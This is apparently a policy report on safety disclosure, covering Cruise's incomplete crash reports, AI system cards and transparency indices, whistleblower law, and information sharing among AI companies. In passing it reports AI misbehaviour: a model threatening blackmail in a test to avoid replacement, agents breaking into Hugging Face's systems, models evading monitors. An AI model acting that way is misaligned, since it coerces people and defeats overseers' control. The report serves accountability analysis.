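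Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging and told them that its car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman. The staff who drafted this sentence shortly after midnight did not know it was wrong. At 3:45 a.m. a safety director told colleagues that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath, and senior leaders discussed this at a 6:45 a.m. meeting. They decided not to amend the company's public statement, and press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately. *Forbes* published a local politician's account of the dragging on 6 October, after Cruise chose not to answer its questions.

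More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed its regulators. At a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team still planned to play the video and wait for questions.

| Date | Who heard from Cruise | What Cruise gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video call in which the picture kept failing and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video three hours later |
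| 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video that, according to the DMV, ended when the car first stopped. Most Cruise staff present said it was the full version, on a poor connection |
| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | A written one-day report without the dragging |
| 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | The full video, without technical problems. Officials noticed the second movement and asked about it |
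| 10 October | NHTSA | A ten-day report with "no updates" |
| 19 October | The utilities commission | The full video, and a written account that mentioned the attempt to pull over but not the dragging |
| 3 November | NHTSA | A 30-day report that said the car had pulled the woman forward |

The afternoon meeting with city officials shows that viewers could understand the full video if they saw it properly. That helps explain why Cruise's staff relied on it, but it does not excuse their failure to mention the dragging when the video did not play properly. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

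The written reports are harder to defend because a bad internet connection cannot explain what they left out. NHTSA asked on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it to two lawyers who did. One suggested changes to the wording, but nobody added the dragging. The paralegal was allowed to file the second report without any review. Cruise included the dragging in the third report only after GM and Cruise's chief legal officer intervened.

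NHTSA discovered the dragging when it watched the video Cruise had sent. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into four incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians, two of which it knew about only from social media. Eight days later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely. CBS News reported that the DMV's grounds included misrepresentation of safety information.

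Cruise knew about the dragging within seven hours, so a shorter reporting deadline would not have helped. NHTSA needed somebody to compare the report with the video. In 2026 the agency rejected proposals for independent verification of crash reports, arguing that verification would cause delay and extra work. It does check police reports, news stories and complaints, but the decisive evidence here was the company's own video.

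### Penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's employees had meant to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But in a November 2024 deal with federal prosecutors that let it avoid trial, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reports and California's utilities commission $112,500.

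These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, but losing permission to operate cost the company far more. Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city and recalled 950 cars to change the software. Its chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November 2023, and a month later it cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the crash was probably not the only reason. Still, the DMV could stop Cruise's business in California in a day, whereas DuPont could keep making Teflon while it argued with EPA about reporting rules.

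### Waymo's permit file

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sued the California DMV in January 2022 to keep parts of its permit application secret after someone requested the file under the state's public records law. The disputed passages covered how Waymo would respond to emergencies, what it would do if a car drove somewhere it was not supposed to go, and how well its cars could handle San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills.

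Waymo argued that competitors could use these answers without doing the work behind them, and that companies would be less frank with regulators if their answers became public. A court granted a preliminary injunction the following month. Waymo's first argument is plausible for a detailed description of how its software handles a steep hill, but weaker for the fact that a car cannot handle one, which would be useful to passengers and other road users. Without the passages, outsiders could not judge Waymo's emergency plans or whether the DMV had asked hard enough questions about them.

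Waymo has since disclosed much more about its results. It publishes its crashes along with the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. The federal reports don't include mileage, which is needed to compare risks.

### Why crash counts need miles

Suppose company A's cars drove 60 million miles in a year and company B's drove 3 million, and A reported 60 crashes while B reported 12. A had one crash per million miles and B had four, even though A reported five times as many crashes.

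Even these rates may mislead if the companies drive on different roads. Suppose A drives mostly on motorways, where human drivers also have one such crash per million miles, and B drives in a crowded city centre, where humans have six. A is then no safer than a human driver, while B crashes a third less often than human drivers in the same area.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 60 | 12 |
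| Miles driven | 60 million | 3 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 4 |
| Human crashes per million miles on the same roads | 1 | 6 |
| Difference from human drivers | None | 33% fewer |

Cruise counted the October crash as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. One injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one per 900,000 miles or as low as one per 200 million. A company needs many more miles than that to show that serious crashes are rare.

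Commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but the agency refused. It said the order was an early-warning system for defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can request mileage when it investigates a company. This is reasonable for finding defects, because a single crash was enough to reveal the fault in Cruise's software. But a city deciding which robotaxi company to trust must rely on the mileage that companies choose to publish or the state requires them to report.

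Waymo's staff compared its record with human drivers' in a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the researchers estimated human drivers would have had in the same cities. Readers can match Waymo's list of crashes with the federal reports, but they have to trust the company's mileage and may disagree with how its researchers estimated the human rate. As the unravelling argument predicts, a company with good results has the most reason to publish them, so Waymo's openness is not evidence about its competitors.

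### Tesla's crash descriptions

Tesla has asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions in its crash reports and the versions of its driver-assistance system. When *The Washington Post* sued the agency for such records, Tesla argued in a 2025 court filing that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked and count the crashes associated with it.

Rivals might learn something from this about which of Tesla's design changes had worked. But customers would learn the same thing, and under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, a company cannot count it as a trade secret loss when buyers find out that its product is dangerous. Tesla's argument is also weaker for descriptions than for version numbers, because an account of a car running a red light reveals little about the code that controls the car. Waymo generally leaves such accounts unredacted in its own reports.

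Outsiders cannot tell whether a software update made crashes more or less common without the version numbers. They also need the descriptions, in many cases, to tell whether the software made a mistake, the driver overrode it, or somebody else hit the Tesla. The secrecy can therefore also hide evidence in the company's favour.

The unredacted fields still give the public some information. *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* (Walford, 2026) reported in July that Tesla had filed four more reports on its automated driving system, including one classified as a collision under a remote operator. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in the United States in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly running. Redactions in the federal records limited what the public could learn about them.

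## What AI companies publish voluntarily, and what their employees may say

A robotaxi crash usually has witnesses, a police report and a video, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if the company omits something. But when an AI model misbehaves in its developer's own tests, outsiders find out only if the developer or one of its employees tells them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They know what text and code they trained a model on, and therefore whether that data included the questions in a published safety test. They have the results of their own tests, including tests of versions they never released. They also know which safeguards failed and how, for instance what wording got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. They may use a model inside the company for months before anyone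 outside hears of it.

### System cards and safety frameworks

Much of what the public learns about a new model's dangers comes from its system card, the company's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. A typical card describes the training data in a few general sentences. It also reports whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, how often it refuses harmful requests, and whether it deceives people in tests. Some cards include findings from independent evaluators, but the company decides what to publish.

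Companies do publish bad news in these documents. In May 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in a fictional office, where the model read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs. No law required Anthropic to report this result, which brought the company unflattering headlines.

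A company can also publish a model card late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models and responding to given levels of risk. For example, a company might promise to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

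Outsiders can compare a company's system cards with its framework and complain if the two don't match, but the company can rewrite the framework. OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so.

### Scoring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Of these indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI.

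The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the models' effects. They usually published the results of safety tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

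The fall in scores since 2024 probably exaggerates how much companies have cut back on disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still the latest edition on the project's home page, made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. The new companies don't explain the whole fall, because six companies that had taken part before lost an average of 15.5 points. Some of those losses may reflect missing submissions from companies. Mistral, which lost the most at 37 points, was one of six companies whose information the researchers had to gather themselves. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, revealed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

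The total is also a poor guide to safety, because a company earns points for disclosing its water consumption and organisation chart as well as its safety tests.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an excellent one. The unravelling argument depends on buyers who reward disclosure, and few people choose a chatbot based on how much its maker discloses. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions before they buy.

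Governments have tried to get more disclosure by asking companies for promises. The Biden administration secured voluntary commitments on AI safety from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that the companies had kept their commitments.

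The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company that has excellent security but doesn't disclose it scores the same as a company with none, and some of the 16 hardly develop models. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. But nobody had set up a way to monitor the other seven, so the public could not tell whether companies had changed anything after signing. Companies have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, but they could still let an outside auditor inspect those defences and publish the verdict.

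Voluntary disclosure is no better among large companies in general. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 percent of the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledged no AI risks. Almost none mentioned dangerous capabilities or the pressure to release AI before rivals do, although experts ranked both among the most severe risks. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for addressing a risk were no more likely than other companies to acknowledge it.

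Saeri and colleagues cite climate disclosure as a precedent for the standard reporting they recommend. After the UK required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar European ones. Putting mine-safety records in financial reports had an effect of similar size.

### Models used inside the company

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, but by then the model may have been doing important work inside the company for some time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that write a developer's code, run its experiments or generate training data for the next model. If such a model were misaligned, it could distort safety research or corrupt its successor's training before any customer had used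 it. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers answer questions on four subjects:

| Subject | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models score on tests of AI research skill, and how far they surpass the public ones |
| Use | How long the models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
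| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses it forbids, who has access, and what it will do about worrying behaviour |

Companies would report test scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. They would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality.

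Answering these questions carries risks. A rival that learned how much computing power a company devotes to its internal models might speed up its own automation of research. A detailed account of the monitoring would help attackers, and perhaps the models themselves, evade it. Both risks are better reasons for confidential disclosure than for silence. Charnock and colleagues concede that a company may also look bad if it admits that its models work for days with little supervision, and that summaries cannot remove this risk. But embarrassment does not justify secrecy, just as lost pesticide sales did not justify it in *Monsanto*.

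Under their proposal, a company could truthfully report that it uses models "for coding" and tell the public almost nothing, so the proposal's usefulness depends heavily on who sees the details. David Rein of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal models and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about and so could not have disclosed in its own summary.

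### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, partly to ensure they do not hack other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator must each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board must receive everyone's reports.

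Under this arrangement, bad news should reach directors who can act on it. At Cruise, an independent committee might have asked why the company's public statements left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But press accounts of the accord mention no requirement to publish the auditors' reports or send them to a regulator.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono considered the agreement in many ways a positive step but thought it left other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment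 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

INPO's inspections of nuclear plants are private too, but INPO has the NRC's powers behind it. An AI company that ignores its auditor faces no comparable threat under the accord. The public cannot apply much pressure either if it never learns what the auditor found.

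Other recent arrangements are no more open. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government and the leading developers had agreed in August on a voluntary framework for frontier models, and that the government kept the text private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined what 13 developers had made public about their models' effects, and criticised voluntary commitments and new laws for increasingly directing disclosure "behind closed doors". Private disclosure is easier to defend for an unrepaired weakness than for an auditor's overall conclusion.

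### Unpublished safety research

Companies also decide whether to publish what they learn about preventing harm. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably beneficial, but worried that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities would tighten the race between developers.

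Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and a safety precaution would delay its model by four months. It can take the precaution and still finish first. If it publishes its other research and its lead shrinks to two months, taking the precaution will let the rival finish first. But if it publishes the precaution itself, the rival can adopt it too and may find a way to make it quicker.

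The case for sharing safety research is that a safeguard used by one company does not protect people from another company's model. Publishing also lets other researchers find mistakes in a method and saves rivals from repeating failed experiments. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI later dismissed, were among the lead authors on a 2025 paper by researchers from several companies about reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. They warned that this method was fragile because some ways of training a model could make its reasoning less revealing, a warning that was useful only if every developer heard it.

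Companies have three main replies. The first is that researchers who spend a month preparing a paper and removing confidential details could have spent it on the next safety problem. That is a reason to publish short notes instead of polished papers, and it hardly applies to results that staff have already written up for their colleagues.

Rivalry is a stronger reason for secrecy than Bostrom's division suggests, because the same work can improve both safety and the product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, now part of Google, published a way to train AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They meant it partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it later became one of the techniques behind ChatGPT. A company might reasonably delay publishing such a method, but, as with the solvent maker's process, that doesn't justify hiding a danger.

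Some research could also help people misuse AI. A paper explaining exactly how a filter detects questions about nerve agents would help someone get past it. The company can treat such a paper like a report of an unfixed software flaw, by warning other developers before publishing.

Selective disclosure is also a problem in AI. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some "strategic" papers for six months. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The employee said it had also blocked one on weaknesses in ChatGPT, for fear of seeming hostile. DeepMind replied that it routinely publishes research on security flaws. Readers cannot tell how many unfavourable papers go unpublished, and AI has no equivalent of the register that records drug trials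 before they begin.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

If a company keeps a danger to itself, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. Most employees have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to share confidential information. Until 2024, OpenAI also required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, even using public information, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

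Kelsey Piper of *Vox* revealed the terms in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

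On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The solvent maker's employees were in the same position. The letter asked companies to:

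- stop forbidding criticism about risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks with the public after other routes have failed

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline.

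The last request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected those staff to go public later. His objection resembles O'Neill's argument about candour and may well be true. But under the letter's terms, employees could go public only if the company had no adequate internal process, so a company could largely avoid the problem by creating a process that staff trusted.

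### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes reporting duties on AI companies and protects some of their employees. Developers of frontier models may not punish covered employees for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

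Critics say the law covers too few people. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, who do much of the testing of AI models. A salesperson who happens to find a hidden test result must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

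SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who discovered that a chatbot was encouraging individual users to harm themselves would probably not be protected unless the company had also broken the law. The law doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist or an outside safety organisation either. One reason for this limit is that officials are less likely than a newspaper to publish a dangerous detail. But if an official ignores a report, the employee has no protected way to take it elsewhere.

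The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more dangers. It would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and it would cover reports of substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security even if no law had been broken. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. Duball described Congress as still at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September 2026.

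### Resignations and dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026

That autumn, according to Duball, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns internally about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing. The report was based on company emails.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and did slow down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). Robinson's criticism deserves attention because few people knew more about what went into those reports. But former employees can share their judgement much more safely than they can release the documents behind it, so outsiders had little evidence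 to check either side's claims.

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). The three were Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. An OpenAI spokesperson said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company's initial statements identified neither the information nor the organisation (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

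A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time", which encouraged staff to consult independent safety organisations. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so working with outsiders was part of the job. The three argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get people fired in October, their former colleagues could not know what was allowed and would be afraid to speak.

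OpenAI responded on 9 October that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true. A company must be able to stop staff from passing on unreleased research or security details, even to well-intentioned people. But other employees saw three safety researchers lose their jobs over contact with a safety organisation, and may have become more cautious whatever the reason for the dismissals.

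OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety precautions after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal.

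SB 53 would probably have given the three researchers little protection for sharing information with an outside organisation, because such organisations are not among the recipients it lists. The researchers also described their actions as ordinary collaboration, not whistleblowing. In their letter, they called for clear procedures for working with third parties. OpenAI could publish rules on what its safety staff may share with independent evaluators, and who must approve it, without revealing confidential research.

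## Safety information shared between competing AI companies

OpenAI shares some safety information with its competitors under a formal agreement, although it dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with outsiders. Such agreements are hard to reach because each company would like to learn from its rivals' mistakes without revealing its own.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, described AI safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by holding back. They argued that a company that cuts back on safety testing can release its product sooner, and that its rivals may then cut back too. Drug companies also race each other, but regulation and lawsuits make selling an unsafe drug expensive. Askell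 and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI. They acknowledged that the problem is less serious if being first brings little advantage.

Their argument is about how much companies invest in safety, but it also applies to sharing what they learn. Suppose two companies each discover ways that people attack their models. A rival's warnings are worth 3 units to a company, and sharing its own warnings costs it 1 unit in staff time and lost advantage. The company's gain then depends on what both of them do:

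| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | 2 | −1 |
| Company withholds | 3 | 0 |

Both companies do better if both share than if neither does. But a company gains one more unit by withholding than by sharing, whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to share even if it trusts its rival completely.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Applied to this example, they are:

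- each company is more confident that the other will share
- both gain more when both share
- a company loses less if it shares and the other does not
- a company gains less by withholding while the other shares
- both lose more if neither shares

Suppose the companies agree to cut off anyone who contributes nothing, so that a company that withholds gets only 1 unit from a rival that shares, instead of 3. If p is the probability that the rival shares, sharing is now the better choice when

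2p − (1 − p) > p, which means p > 1/2.

If the companies also share a reputation, as nuclear utilities do, both may suffer when neither warns the other. If that loss is half a unit each, a company should share when p is above 1/3.

Companies that exchange safety information repeatedly can also punish a rival for withholding it one month by withholding their own the next, which makes cooperation easier than in a single exchange. But withholding can be hard to detect, because a company that contributes no warnings may be hiding them or may have found none, just as a seller who discloses nothing may have no test results.

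### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers founded in July 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to exchange such information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI is not a member, and neither are the Chinese companies that make the best open models.

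The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. One example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets around a model's safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share what they know about likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

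A company that receives a warning may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or designing tests. This limits what the sharing company can lose, though a rival's engineers cannot easily forget what they have read when they return to their own product.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the Forum used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum also planned to invite other frontier AI companies to take part. In May it credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

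The Forum has published the categories and permitted uses but not the agreement itself, so outsiders cannot check whether members must ever share a particular finding, how quickly they must share it, or what happens to a company that receives information but shares none. The Forum calls the sharing voluntary, which suggests that members have few firm duties. Its updates do not include the number of warnings or identify a safeguard that one company repaired because of another's warning. By comparison, aviation's data pool is confidential but still gave crash investigators a count of close encounters near Washington.

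The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish how many warnings each member sent and how many led to fixes. This would also give members more reason to share, because they could see that others were doing so.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a company discovers that criminals have used a new jailbreak to make its model attack hospital computers. Describing the jailbreak to other developers so that they can block it is information sharing. Notifying a government agency of the attacks is incident reporting. Stopping the attacks, repairing the safeguard and helping the hospitals recover is incident response.

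The Forum's agreement provides for sharing safety information among its members, but Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, is not a member. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the two companies did not speak right away.

The Forum recommends that companies share near misses voluntarily rather than be required to report them, because too many compulsory reports could make the serious ones harder to notice. Pilots also report near misses voluntarily, but NASA publishes their reports without names, whereas the Forum's members share theirs only with each other. If near misses went only to the Forum, a government could not see a pattern in them before somebody was hurt.

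The Forum also warns against requiring companies to report a finding to a regulator once they share it with other companies, since they might then share less. This concern is fair for tentative findings, but telling rivals first should not exempt a company from an existing duty to report a serious incident.

Its third concern is that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because companies need time to find the cause of an incident. Regulators can deal with this by asking for the basic facts immediately and the explanation later. Cruise, for example, could report that its car had dragged a pedestrian without knowing why.

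### Warnings about copied models

In April 2026, news outlets reported that AI companies were sharing information about rivals that copied their models. Rivals usually copy a model through distillation, which is training one model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but it also lets a rival acquire abilities that another company spent heavily to develop.

Protection against copying has commercial value, so these reports may show companies sharing most readily what protects their own business. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, made the safety case for such sharing to a House subcommittee in June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He said that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so if the copier releases its model openly, criminals can use those abilities with no safeguard to stop them. He also asked for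 clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

His safety argument is sound, but it does not remove the suspicion. A company that warns others about someone copying AI models reveals little about its own mistakes and may help stop a competitor. If it admits that its own model evaded the staff monitoring it, rivals can use that against it, and it gets nothing back unless they are equally frank. Such an admission may be more useful to the public. The Forum's categories are broad enough to include it, but most of its examples involve outsiders who attack or misuse a model.

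Companies can still do some good even if they share only what suits them. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a warning from one company can protect people who use a rival's product.

### Why exchanges between competitors can be unlawful

The Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

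Exchanging information can harm competition even if the companies promise each other nothing. Suppose two companies are rushing to release their next models in March because each fears the other will be first. If each learns that the other won't be ready before September, both can slow down, and customers wait six months longer. A court may also treat an exchange of sensitive plans as evidence of a secret agreement.

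The risk therefore depends on what the companies exchange and what they do with it. These are rough categories, and a court would look closely at the facts:

| What the companies do | Probable risk under existing law |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about a jailbreak or an attacker | Low, because they still compete for customers |
| Share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour | Low, if they use it only for safety |
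| Agree on common safety tests | Moderate, and higher if the tests shut out competitors |
| Reveal the abilities and release dates of future models | Higher, because rivals may compete less hard |
| Agree to delay a release | High, even if their motive is safety |
| Exchange planned prices | Very high |

Most of what the Forum describes belongs in the first two rows. Capabilities of concern is the category closest to competitively sensitive information, because a company that warns others that its new model can break into well-defended computers also reveals to rivals how good that model is. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law.

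Good intentions are a weak defence for companies that agree to compete less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had barred one another from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

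### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers two very different kinds of conduct.

Its first exemption would let companies exchange information or help one another in good faith to deal with a listed risk. The listed risks include theft or copying of models by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over an AI system. The list also covers AI that improves itself in ways that create those dangers. Companies that received information would need internal controls to stop their staff from using it for other purposes. Companies still could not fix prices, divide up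 markets, organise boycotts or exchange information about prices and costs.

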